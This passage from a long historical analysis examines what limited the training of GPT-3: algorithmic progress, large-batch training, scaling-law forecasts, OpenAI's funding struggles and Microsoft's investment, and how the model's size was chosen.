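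### Whether the methods could have come earlier

The 41-day figure is for a transformer, a design from 2017. Before then, the standard choice was the LSTM, a network from the 1990s that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured how fast methods improved by fitting a scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In this scaling law, each parameter and each token counts for more in later years. The compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, matching GPT-2 with 2012 methods would have taken about 1,000 times as much compute, or more than a century on BlueGene/L at its Linpack speed. Across the interval, the multiple ranges from about 60 to several hundred thousand. Methods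 from 2005 were presumably worse, but the data do not go back that far.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, with an interval of 3 to 46. They treated the saving as nearly the same for runs of any size, but warned that the benefit of a new method may depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two models' scaling curves gives a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical level for notable models in 2023.

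GPT-2's compute falls between those levels. An LSTM trained on BlueGene/L for 41 days would therefore have predicted text about as well as a transformer trained with 3 × 10^18 to 13 × 10^18 FLOP, which is roughly what the first transformer took in 2017. An LSTM would have needed at least nine years on the machine to reach GPT-2's level. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers. But it suggests that dynomight's survivors, with one encouraging sentence and the best network of 2005, would have been disappointed by their first big run and would have had to trust the sentence enough to look for a better network.

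Researchers in 2005 would also have needed a lot of computing to find a method like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers with small computers may pass it over. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because their runs were growing, and would otherwise have looked for other kinds of methods. On either account, the transformer was partly a product of cheap computing. Both explanations fit dynomight's cycle, and they make it hard to treat methods as a separate obstacle that a clever person could have removed in 2005.

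### Getting many chips to work on one run

BlueGene/L's 500 copies of GPT-2 would have run into a further problem, which also held back GPU clusters until about 2017. Giving each chip its own copy of the network and its own examples is called data parallelism. The chips average their gradients, which describe how the error changes with each parameter, and every copy makes the same adjustment:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient

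A batch is the set of examples used to calculate one adjustment. Each chip needs enough examples to run efficiently, so adding chips means enlarging the batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate average, but the network makes fewer adjustments in each pass through the data. In a standard test of image recognition, a network called ResNet-50 goes through ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures 90 times. With batches of 256 pictures, it makes about 450,000 adjustments. With batches of 8,192, it makes only about 14,000, so it learns less if each adjustment stays the same size.

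According to OpenAI's 2018 post on training compute, large runs from 2014 to 2016 typically used 10 to 100 GPUs, and diminishing returns from data parallelism gave developers little reason to use more. Buying more chips would not have made useful runs much larger, so for a time technical knowledge, more than money, limited their size.

In June 2017, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook showed in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* how to train with much larger batches. They multiplied the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. If the gradient hardly changes over 32 small steps, one step 32 times as long ends up in nearly the same place. This assumption fails at the start of training, when the network changes quickly, so they began with a low learning rate and raised it gradually over the first five passes through the data. With 8 GPUs and batches of 256 images, ResNet-50 took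 29 hours to train. With 256 GPUs and batches of 8,192, it took one hour and was just as accurate. Accuracy fell rapidly with batches larger than about 8,000.

Training runs passed that ceiling before the end of the year. In November, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) reported training the same network in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, with batches of about 32,000 pictures and further changes to the early part of training. OpenAI later noted that batches of tens of thousands also worked for language, and batches of millions for a program that plays the video game Dota 2, though the benefit of larger batches still fell off at a point that varied by task.

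None of this required a new kind of chip. Goyal and colleagues used ordinary Ethernet connections, and the rule for the learning rate had already appeared in earlier papers, although they found that few researchers knew of it. An earlier attempt to raise the batch size from 128 to 1,024 images had lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Goyal and colleagues also list small programming mistakes that let training finish but make the network worse, with no obvious sign of the cause. A team training GPT-2 on BlueGene/L in 2005 would have had to discover all this during runs that took months.

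### Baidu's forecast

By the end of 2017 researchers had the transformer and could train one network on a thousand GPUs. They also had a good forecast of what scale would bring. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, came from the Chinese internet company Baidu and appeared two years before OpenAI's scaling laws. The researchers trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on steadily larger portions of a dataset, searching each time for the best model size. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. In every field the error followed a power law:

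error ≈ constant × (amount of data)^(−b)

The exponent b sets how fast the error falls. It was about 0.07 for models that predict words, 0.30 for speech and up to 0.35 for images. The best model size also grew predictably with the amount of data, roughly as the data to the power 0.7 for models that predict words. Hestness and colleagues concluded that larger datasets and models would reliably improve accuracy, and that companies could use the curves to decide how much computing power to buy.

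No run on the scale of GPT-3 followed at Baidu or anywhere else for more than two years. The reasons have to be inferred, but one may be that language improved the least with more data of the four fields. Halving the error took about 10 times as much data for speech recognition and about 36,000 times as much for word-level language models, so a company that sold speech recognition had good reason to spend its money on speech. Another reason may be that Hestness and colleagues treated language models mainly as components of speech and translation systems.

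They were also short of usable computing. Their largest models often ran out of GPU memory. Spreading the work over more chips would have helped, but it required significant changes to their software. Some runs took six weeks, and they expected certain larger ones to take months or years, which they considered impractical. They argued for more computing, but they also concluded that because the curves were so regular, researchers could look for better designs on small datasets and scale up the best ones later.

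The forecast for language was probably also too pessimistic. Hestness and colleagues found that changing the design lowered the curve without making it steeper, but for language they had tested only recurrent networks such as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues found a steeper curve for the transformer. If compute grows with data times model size, Hestness and colleagues' figures imply that ten times the compute lowers a language model's error by about 9 percent, while OpenAI later found 11 percent for transformers. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they come from different texts.

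GPT-2 provided better evidence of the practical value of a lower error. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who introduced the model, found that its performance on practical tasks rose steadily with the logarithm of its size. On a test of answering questions about a document, it matched or beat three of four existing systems without using any of the test's 127,000 training examples. Even the largest version had not learned all it could from its training text, so OpenAI could expect a larger model to do better.

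## OpenAI's search for money and chips, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI's founders had spent more than a year and a half looking for money to pay for computing by the time GPT-2 gave them a reason to train a larger language model. Much of their correspondence is now public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and the largest early donor, sued. He filed the current suit in 2024, accusing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the laboratory's nonprofit mission. The suit came to trial in April 2026 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails from the court files and OpenAI's posts.

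Both OpenAI and Musk had reasons to stress how much money the laboratory needed. OpenAI (2024) published a selection of emails to argue that only investors could pay for the research and that its leaders therefore had little choice but to set up a company. For Musk, a desperate need for money makes his early donations look more important and helps explain an offer in 2018 to attach OpenAI to Tesla. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and calls one large batch a partial record that Musk's side selected. The witnesses also had a lot at stake. Brockman testified that his share of OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

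The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, though many were pitches to a donor. OpenAI's tax returns and the internal emails of Microsoft managers, who had no reason to exaggerate OpenAI's needs, provide a check on both.

### Ideas and salaries

In November 2015, as OpenAI's founders drafted their announcement, Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number than 100 million dollars "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a commitment of a billion dollars and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI received far less, with contributions from 2016 to 2018 totalling about 97 million dollars. Musk gave about 38 million dollars between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS News, and Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organisation, recommended a grant of 30 million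 over three years.

In OpenAI's first year, the founders worried more about people than about chips. In February 2016 Musk said he was surprised that AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He added that computers might also be too slow, but that there was no way to tell. He wrote that powerful ideas come from top people, and that massive clusters are well worth getting but "play a less important role".

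Top researchers were expensive to hire. Two days later Brockman reported that OpenAI was offering new researchers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. One candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, and another $765,000 at Google, mostly in shares. Musk told Brockman to offer more. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which reproduces figures from OpenAI's tax returns, shows that salaries took about 59 percent of its spending in 2016. Sutskever alone received $1.9 million.

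Computing cost OpenAI little at first, because cloud companies wanted the publicity. Amazon had sold it 50 million dollars' worth of computing for 10 million, and in September 2016 Microsoft offered 60 million dollars' worth for 10 million, over three years on its cloud service, Azure. The draft terms would also have required OpenAI to promote Microsoft's software, which made Musk feel "nauseous". Microsoft dropped that condition and reduced the offer to 50 million dollars' worth. Altman would have preferred a donation of spare machine time, but the research team wanted to be sure of having capacity when they needed it.

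PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* gives the prices from Microsoft's internal emails. Azure's list price was 1.15 dollars per GPU-hour, and OpenAI paid 0.24 dollars. At that rate, 10 million dollars bought about 42 million GPU-hours, enough to keep 1,600 GPUs busy for three years. Those hours were worth 48 million dollars at list price, which fits the reduced offer, although Microsoft's managers kept describing the deal as 60 million dollars' worth for 10 million.

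### The case for a bigger cluster

Sixteen months after ranking clusters below ideas, Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to "the ability to run big experiments quickly" in an update to Musk on 12 June 2017. Sutskever considered running many experiments at once much less useful. The update explained that a large cluster could previously only run more experiments, so a university group could still compete with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of GPUs and hundreds of ordinary processors to run one experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could manage in about the same time. Sutskever wrote that this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

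That month Facebook's researchers published their method for training on 256 GPUs, and Sutskever cited it in a longer memo on 12 July. Extra chips could now speed up a single run, so OpenAI had a use for thousands of them, and its shortage of money began to matter.

The July memo also offered a rule for how large a run could usefully be. AI breakthroughs, Sutskever wrote, had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers cannot keep its details in their heads and improve on it. If it takes less time, they simply choose a bigger model. The length of a run therefore stays about the same, and its size depends on the hardware:

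largest useful run ≈ number of chips × achieved speed per chip × 10 days

Sutskever called this "a statement about human psychology more than about AI" and gave no data for it. AlexNet, which took five to six days to train, roughly fits the rule. Google's 28-day search for network designs does not, although no researcher had to follow each step. GPT-3 does not fit either. At the speed OpenAI measured, training it in ten days would have taken about 14,800 V100 chips, more than Microsoft's whole machine had.

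The rule makes most sense for exploratory work, where the result of one experiment determines the next. Once researchers can test ideas on small models and predict how a large one will perform, they have less need to finish the large one in a week. The rule may have described how OpenAI worked in 2017 quite well but may not have been a lasting limit on anyone.

Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The purchase would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. The purchase price works out to about $2,700 for each additional GPU, less than a quarter of the price of a V100, so Sutskever was probably thinking of consumer graphics cards. Many laboratories used them until Nvidia changed its terms of service, which drew complaints, according to an email to Musk in March 2018. A cluster of 5,000 such cards would have had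 well under half the computing power of the machine Microsoft later built.

In the same memo, Sutskever said he wanted to expand the staff from 55 to 80 by January 2018, 120 a year later and 200 by January 2020, because the laboratory was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that 95 percent of progress came from big experiments, unless the shortage of GPUs limited the size of each experiment and the shortage of researchers limited the number of ideas worth testing. Sutskever also listed ideas that the field still lacked, such as how to make a system use what it learned on one task for another, but he expected researchers to find them if they had enough hardware to run the right experiments.

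Sutskever considered money, which was needed for both chips and staff, the biggest need outside the founders' control. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can, would take less than $10 billion of hardware. He also forecast that hardware for neural networks would get ten times faster every year for four or five years. Epoch AI later measured that chip speed grew about 1.4-fold a year, so larger runs needed far more money than his forecast implied.

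To show Musk what OpenAI was up against, Sutskever estimated what its rivals had:

| Laboratory | GPUs, by Sutskever's estimate in July 2017 |
| --- | --- |
| Google Brain | about 100,000 |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo |
| OpenAI | 600 |

Only the last row is first-hand. Sutskever had worked at Google but had left by the end of 2015, and he was writing to a donor who feared that Google would win. Even if the figure for Google Brain was right, the 100,000 GPUs were shared among many researchers and were not a cluster for one run. The AlphaGo figure is a more useful comparison, because Sutskever was asking for as many GPUs for all of OpenAI as he believed DeepMind had rented for that one project.

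Musk did not object. He had answered the June update by proposing to find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint". After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman noted Musk's answer on GPUs as "do what we need to do". But OpenAI does not seem to have bought the cluster. Its 2018 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, lists equipment that originally cost only 1.9 million dollars. OpenAI rented most of its computing instead.

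### Microsoft's refusal

The project that needed the most computing was a program to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five players. In June 2017 Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and asked for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at a simplified one-on-one version. When Nadella sent congratulations, Altman asked him for help with the full game.

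Altman thought the computing would cost "something like $300M at Azure list prices", of which OpenAI could pay some "but not that much". At the 2016 list price, that sum would have rented 10,000 GPUs for three years, though newer chips would have cost more. It was about nine times what OpenAI received in contributions in 2017.

Microsoft had expected to lose 15 million dollars over three years on the 2016 deal, but OpenAI was using up its allowance in half that time. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, put the loss on the new request at about 150 million dollars, which "frankly makes it a non-starter". The numbers were "huge even for Microsoft". To justify them, Zander wanted to see more than 500 million dollars of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently, according to Windows Central.

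Altman came back with a smaller proposal, in which OpenAI would share its technology with Microsoft's Xbox games division. The Xbox team liked the idea but was unwilling to pay for the additional $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits that OpenAI wanted.

By January 2018 Microsoft's managers were debating whether to continue working with OpenAI. Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than anyone inside Microsoft or among its customers, but complained that Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing from the work. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, doubted that AGI was close and wrote that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". The managers worried that if they refused to continue, OpenAI might move to Amazon, criticise Azure in public and then invent something important, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft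 wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026).

The published objections concern cost and return, and nobody argues in them that Microsoft could not get the chips. OpenAI then rented computing power for the Dota project from Google, the competitor its founders feared most. So at the scale OpenAI wanted in 2017, the limit was capital, because anyone who could pay for hardware could get it.

The limit was also less severe than the request suggests. OpenAI's program beat a team of very strong players in a public match in 2018, and OpenAI's entire cloud bill that year was about $30.6 million. Google's prices are not public, so OpenAI may have received much more computing than that sum would normally buy. Still, it made most of the progress it had promised Microsoft without a subsidy close to $300 million.

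### A chip company, and the question of control

OpenAI's founders also considered owning a chip design. Cerebras, a Californian start-up, was developing an accelerator for neural networks. In the July 2017 memo, Sutskever judged its design to be far ahead of both Google's TPU and a rival card, and thought exclusive access would put OpenAI ahead of everyone. The founders talked to Musk about merging with Cerebras, and a week later Sutskever's list of coming work included negotiating the terms.

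OpenAI and Cerebras did not merge. A merger would have done little in the short term to increase the size of OpenAI's training runs, because Cerebras had no chip to deliver. In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, wrote that OpenAI should be able to test one that August. Brockman and Sutskever had also told Zilis that they were confident about building software but not about hardware.

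The merger talks led to a larger argument about OpenAI's legal form. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and in the summer of 2017 Musk and the other founders agreed that they needed a company. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise much more than 100 million dollars at the start, because they expected the data centre alone to cost that much. Zilis suggested to Musk that a first round of 200 million to 1 billion dollars would satisfy them.

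The plan failed in a dispute over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they feared giving one person "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Nine minutes later Musk broke off the talks and refused further funding unless they committed to staying. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an OpenAI lawyer told the jury Musk had already stopped quarterly donations of $5 million during the negotiations. In early 2018 Musk proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, which by OpenAI's account would have immediately brought a budget of $1 billion, but the team did not want to work there.

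OpenAI was therefore short of capital partly because its founders chose to remain independent. They probably could have had several times their budget in 2017 or 2018 if they had accepted Musk's terms.

OpenAI's leaders looked for other sources of money. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. They considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, but dropped the idea in January 2018 after staff raised concerns and Musk opposed it. At the end of that month, Brockman reported in an email that there was some interest in donating and "very large appetite for investments". He also wrote that OpenAI was losing people almost only over pay. This suggests that more money would have eased the shortage of staff as well as chips.

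Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, was the most pessimistic. He argued that OpenAI could not compete with Google on its existing funding, because computing power was necessary for AGI and perhaps sufficient, and Google could copy any published idea and run it at a larger scale. He estimated that DeepMind had spent around $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, a small sum for a parent company with a profit of about $20 billion. Karpathy saw only Tesla as a possible source of money on Google's scale within a decade. Musk agreed, and left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

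Two emails from the end of that year show how much the need for money depended on the goal. On 17 December Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth". On 26 December Musk answered that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." That was hundreds of times more than GPT-3 required, since the whole project probably cost less than 10 million dollars. But Musk was writing about staying relevant beside Google over the long run, and for that goal his estimate looks more accurate. Brockman testified in 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend 50 billion dollars on computing that year.

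### What OpenAI really spent

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), Brockman told the court that computing had cost OpenAI roughly 30 million dollars in 2017. OpenAI's tax returns contradict that figure.

| Million dollars | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions received | 13.8 | 33.2 | 49.9 |
| Total expenses | 11.2 | 28.7 | 51.5 |
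| Pay and benefits | at least 6.7 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| Computing | at most 4.6 | at most 12.9 | 30.6 |

OpenAI's total expenses in 2017 were less than Brockman's figure for computing alone. Of that total, 12.9 million dollars went to things other than pay and benefits, including computing, rent, travel and lawyers.

The most likely explanation is that Brockman's figure is for 2018, since that year's return lists 30,574,302 dollars in "Cloud Computing Expenses." He may instead have counted computing at list price. With Microsoft's discount, OpenAI could have bought 30 million dollars' worth for a little over 6 million, which would fit within the 2017 accounts. Hardware purchases cannot explain the gap, because OpenAI's buildings and equipment together had a book value of only 1.4 million dollars at the end of 2017.

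The year affects our view of what limited OpenAI. According to its tax returns, OpenAI still spent more on staff than on computing in 2017, when Sutskever called the laboratory short of people. In 2018 its computing bill at least doubled, to 59 percent of all spending, while pay stayed almost flat. If computing had cost 30 million in 2017, it would already have been by far OpenAI's largest expense when Sutskever made his remark.

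The returns also support the founders' claim that donations could not keep up. Contributions in 2018 included 20 million dollars that a donor had pledged the year before. Apart from that pledge, OpenAI took in 30 million and spent 51.5 million. It ended the year with 18.9 million in cash, less than five months' spending, so Altman's assurance to Musk about the next two years must have relied on money that had not yet arrived. An OpenAI officer signed the 2018 return in November 2019, long before the lawsuit gave anyone a reason to make the laboratory look poor.

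### Microsoft's first billion

Altman had been working since early 2018 on a way to take investment without turning OpenAI into an ordinary company. This led in March 2019 to OpenAI LP, which Altman called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, which for the first investors was 100 times their money. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. According to the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI would need "many billions of dollars" for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla's venture firm led the first round.

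In July Microsoft agreed to invest a billion dollars, with an option for a second billion. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to its technology. Microsoft accounted for 85 percent of all the money invested, so the other investors had put in only about $180 million.

In October, Vanian (2019) reported in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that Altman insisted the billion was cash, not Azure credits. OpenAI could pay salaries with the money, but Brockman confirmed that it would run its projects only on Azure, so whatever it spent on computing went back to Microsoft. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would be worth far more to Microsoft than the capped return.

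Eighteen months earlier Microsoft had been unwilling to provide 35 to 50 million dollars in credits. In a June 2019 email, Scott wrote that he had compared Google's ability to train large models with Microsoft's and become "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to Hood as the reason for the investment. He later testified that he and Scott had also come to think OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Bill Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to do its own research. Scott's email is stronger evidence of why Microsoft invested than Nadella's testimony, which came after ChatGPT had made the investment look very good. Scott wrote the email at the time, and it first became public in a different case, the antitrust suit against Google.

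The terms had also changed since January 2018, when Nadella complained that Microsoft got nothing back from OpenAI. The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft a licence, a captive customer and an effective veto over major decisions. As a nonprofit asking for a discount, OpenAI could not have offered Microsoft a stake in its success.

OpenAI lacked capital, one of the five limits, largely because of what Microsoft's managers knew and were willing to commit to. Microsoft could have afforded the 2017 request but turned it down because its managers did not expect the work to be worth the loss. Once they had better evidence and a better contract, Microsoft put up more than three times the list price of the computing Altman had asked for.

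### Games before language

If OpenAI had had more money in 2017, it would have spent it on the projects it then believed in. Its main hope was self-play, in which copies of a program compete against each other. The copies improve together, so the program always faces an opponent at its own level. Sutskever described this as getting "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can require immensely complex play, and no one has to collect examples. The July memo's plan for reaching AGI included several years of experiments in a "competitive multiagent simulation".

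Language had a small place in these plans. Sutskever predicted convincing chatbots within three years, but the projects in the memo were Dota and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. In January 2018 Brockman still named self-play as OpenAI's credible path. OpenAI published the first GPT that June, but its tax return for the year lists only the robot hand and Dota as accomplishments. Altman did not tell Musk of "fast progress on language" until December, when he hoped to generate short stories and build a good dialogue program in 2019. Part of the Dota team would move to other methods after one last tournament.

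A cluster for Dota would not have been ideal for training a large language model either. In June 2017 each Dota experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores but only "extremely small" neural networks, because much of the computation went into playing the game, as it did for DeepMind's Go programs. OpenAI's engineers would have learned how to run large experiments reliably, but not how to split one very large network across GPUs.

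If Microsoft had agreed to the $300 million in 2017, OpenAI would most likely have built a stronger Dota player sooner. Google's researchers had published the transformer only that June, and OpenAI had not yet trained one as a language model. Lack of money limited the runs OpenAI wanted to do, but these did not include a very large language model because nobody there yet knew of a reason to want one.

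OpenAI could also afford GPT-3 itself from the time it had the idea. Even at full cloud rental prices, the final training run would have cost about 4.6 million dollars, or 15 percent of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2018. But a budget of that size could not provide thousands of fast GPUs in one cluster, which OpenAI got through its agreement with Microsoft.

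## GPT-3: what the run took and what set its size

GPT-3 is largely a bigger GPT-2. OpenAI kept the design, except that some layers compare each token only with nearby ones, and increased the parameter count from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. The largest earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token had 17 billion. The main body of training text grew from 40 gigabytes to 570, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion of GPT-3 among researchers. Training compute rose about 300-fold, assuming GPT-2 took 10^21 FLOP.

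### Chips, people and price

Brown and colleagues had to split the model in two ways to fit it into the memory of their V100s. They divided single layers among several chips and put different layers on different chips, and they chose the network's exact width and depth partly to spread the work evenly among the chips. Each parameter update averaged over 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 passages, so the full run of 300 billion tokens made only about 94,000 updates. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens each. Together these took about 14 percent as much compute as the full model.

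The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. One participant in a discussion among researchers compared projects like GPT-3 to particle accelerator experiments, because they need separate teams for computing infrastructure, algorithms, experiments and the search for harmful behaviour.

The final training run took about 3.6 million GPU-hours, and estimates of its cost differ mainly in the price of each hour. Cottier and colleagues estimate 1.9 million dollars in lost hardware value, or 53 cents an hour. The cloud-rental estimate is 4.6 million dollars, or 1.30 dollars an hour. Some estimates go up to 12 million dollars, or about 3.40 dollars an hour, which is plausible only for a customer with no discount. OpenAI had promised Microsoft all its cloud business, so the lower figures are more likely.

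Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile of the researcher who led the project, puts the cost much higher, at tens of millions of dollars. It also reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50 to 60 percent of its computing for GPT-3. The higher figure makes sense if it covers everything that ran on that share, including experiments. Half of OpenAI's 2018 computing bill was already 15 million dollars, and the bill was growing.

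### From a bet to a forecast

Amodei believed in scaling up models before anyone at OpenAI had measured the benefits. While working on speech recognition at Baidu, Amodei had seen accuracy improve smoothly as models grew. In 2017 Amodei wrote colleagues a long memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", arguing that intelligent behaviour comes mostly from a large, loosely structured mass of computing under the right training conditions, much as snowflakes form by themselves at the right temperature and humidity. Roose published its first ten pages in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*. Several early employees told Roose that the memo had convinced them scale mattered more than they had thought. They said this after the approach had succeeded, and Roose was promoting a book, so these accounts may overstate the memo's influence. OpenAI still put most of its effort into games and a robot hand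 in 2017 and 2018, so the memo did not redirect the laboratory at once.

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues replaced the hunch with a formula:

error = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, assuming the model is the best size for that compute. The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have an error of zero.

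The evidence came from models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, trained on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The formula fitted the results over eight orders of magnitude of training compute. A standard run in the study processed about 130 billion tokens, going through the text several times. At that length, the largest model would have taken about 14 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 took 3,640, so OpenAI was relying on the curve to hold at about 270 times the compute. Over that range, the formula predicts that error falls from 2.33 to 1.76, or 24 percent, meaning the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 10 percent to 17 percent.

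Kaplan and colleagues did not expect the curve to continue forever. They had no theory to explain it, and their results contained a contradiction. They recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with only slightly more text, but the amount of text also limits how low the error can go. If developers followed this advice for long enough, the curve would eventually predict a lower error than that amount of text could support. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, though they thought the number could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute, which was within that range, so the curve might already have failed. Brown and colleagues found at most a slight departure from it.

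The ten people who wrote the scaling study are also among the 31 authors on the GPT-3 paper, which came out four months later. OpenAI therefore almost certainly had the forecast while planning the run, well before other laboratories could read it. Ilya Sutskever and Amodei have said that the scaling laws led them to increase model size so quickly, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?*, Sam Altman recalled a slightly different order, with a "religious level belief" in scale at the start and the scaling results coming later. Both accounts can be true, since belief would explain why the team spent months measuring small models, and the measurements would have made it easier to ask for half the company's computing.

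Some people who wanted to believe the published forecast still doubted it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an online essay about GPT-3's success, Gwern admits to having expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters. Gwern knew the scaling papers, but thought the results of several other large models, including Google's T5 and Meena, suggested that the curves had begun to bend and that further scaling might soon be hard to justify.

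### Why 175 billion

No participant seems to have explained in public why OpenAI settled on 175 billion parameters. The usual explanation, repeated in the 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, is that OpenAI followed the advice in the scaling study. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model more than five times as large and not quite twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Brown and colleagues confirm that they followed this analysis when they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical.

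That explains why GPT-3 was so large for its text, but it does not give the number. Kaplan and colleagues' fitted rule was

best number of parameters = 1.3 billion × C^0.73

OpenAI's own rule for choosing model size gives 310 to 520 billion parameters for GPT-3's training compute, depending on how one corrects for batch size. A model that large would have used up the compute after only 100 to 170 billion tokens, so by this rule GPT-3 should have been two to three times larger and stopped training much earlier.

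There were good practical reasons to train a smaller model. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model at 0.6 times the best size needs only 20 percent more compute to reach the same error, and it takes less compute to use afterwards. They also observed that hardware constraints often led researchers to train smaller models for longer. Storing a model of 400 billion parameters would have required 25 V100s, against 11 for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues call their model "200B" in one place, so they may have aimed for 200 billion parameters and ended up with 175 billion after fitting the layers to the machine.

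The clearest sign of a tight budget is that OpenAI did not retrain GPT-3 after finding a mistake in its training data. Test results mean little if a model has already seen the questions and answers, so Brown and colleagues tried to remove text that overlapped with their tests, but a bug in the filter left some of it in. They wrote that "due to the cost of training it was not feasible to retrain the model", so they estimated how much the leftover text had affected each result.

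This shows that OpenAI could not treat a second run as routine, but it is weaker evidence that money set the size of the first. The overlap made little difference on most tests, so retraining would have brought little benefit. Microsoft had also agreed to invest $1 billion the summer before, and even a $4.6 million run would have used less than half a percent of that. OpenAI may have been more concerned about tying up machines for months while other projects waited for them.

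*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) also describes the usual practice in terms of machine time. A laboratory knows how many accelerators it has and how long it wants to use them, and it picks a model size to fit. Training a model of that size is typically feasible only once. The paper came from DeepMind, so it is not a first-hand account of GPT-3, but it is consistent with the remark about retraining.

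At the speed OpenAI measured, Microsoft's 10,000 GPUs could have done six times GPT-3's training compute in three months, and half of them could have done three times GPT-3's compute, so the cluster was large enough for a bigger run. If Amodei's project already had half of OpenAI's computing, giving it everything would at most have doubled the run in the same time, so running for longer offered more. But OpenAI would have had to wait longer for a result and risk losing more if the run failed, on its first attempt at a model about 100 times larger than its last. A run more than six times larger would have taken more than three months or needed another cluster, and Microsoft had taken six months to deliver the first one.

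### The wrong balance of size and text

Two years after GPT-3, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that models of its kind were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and applied three methods to find the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

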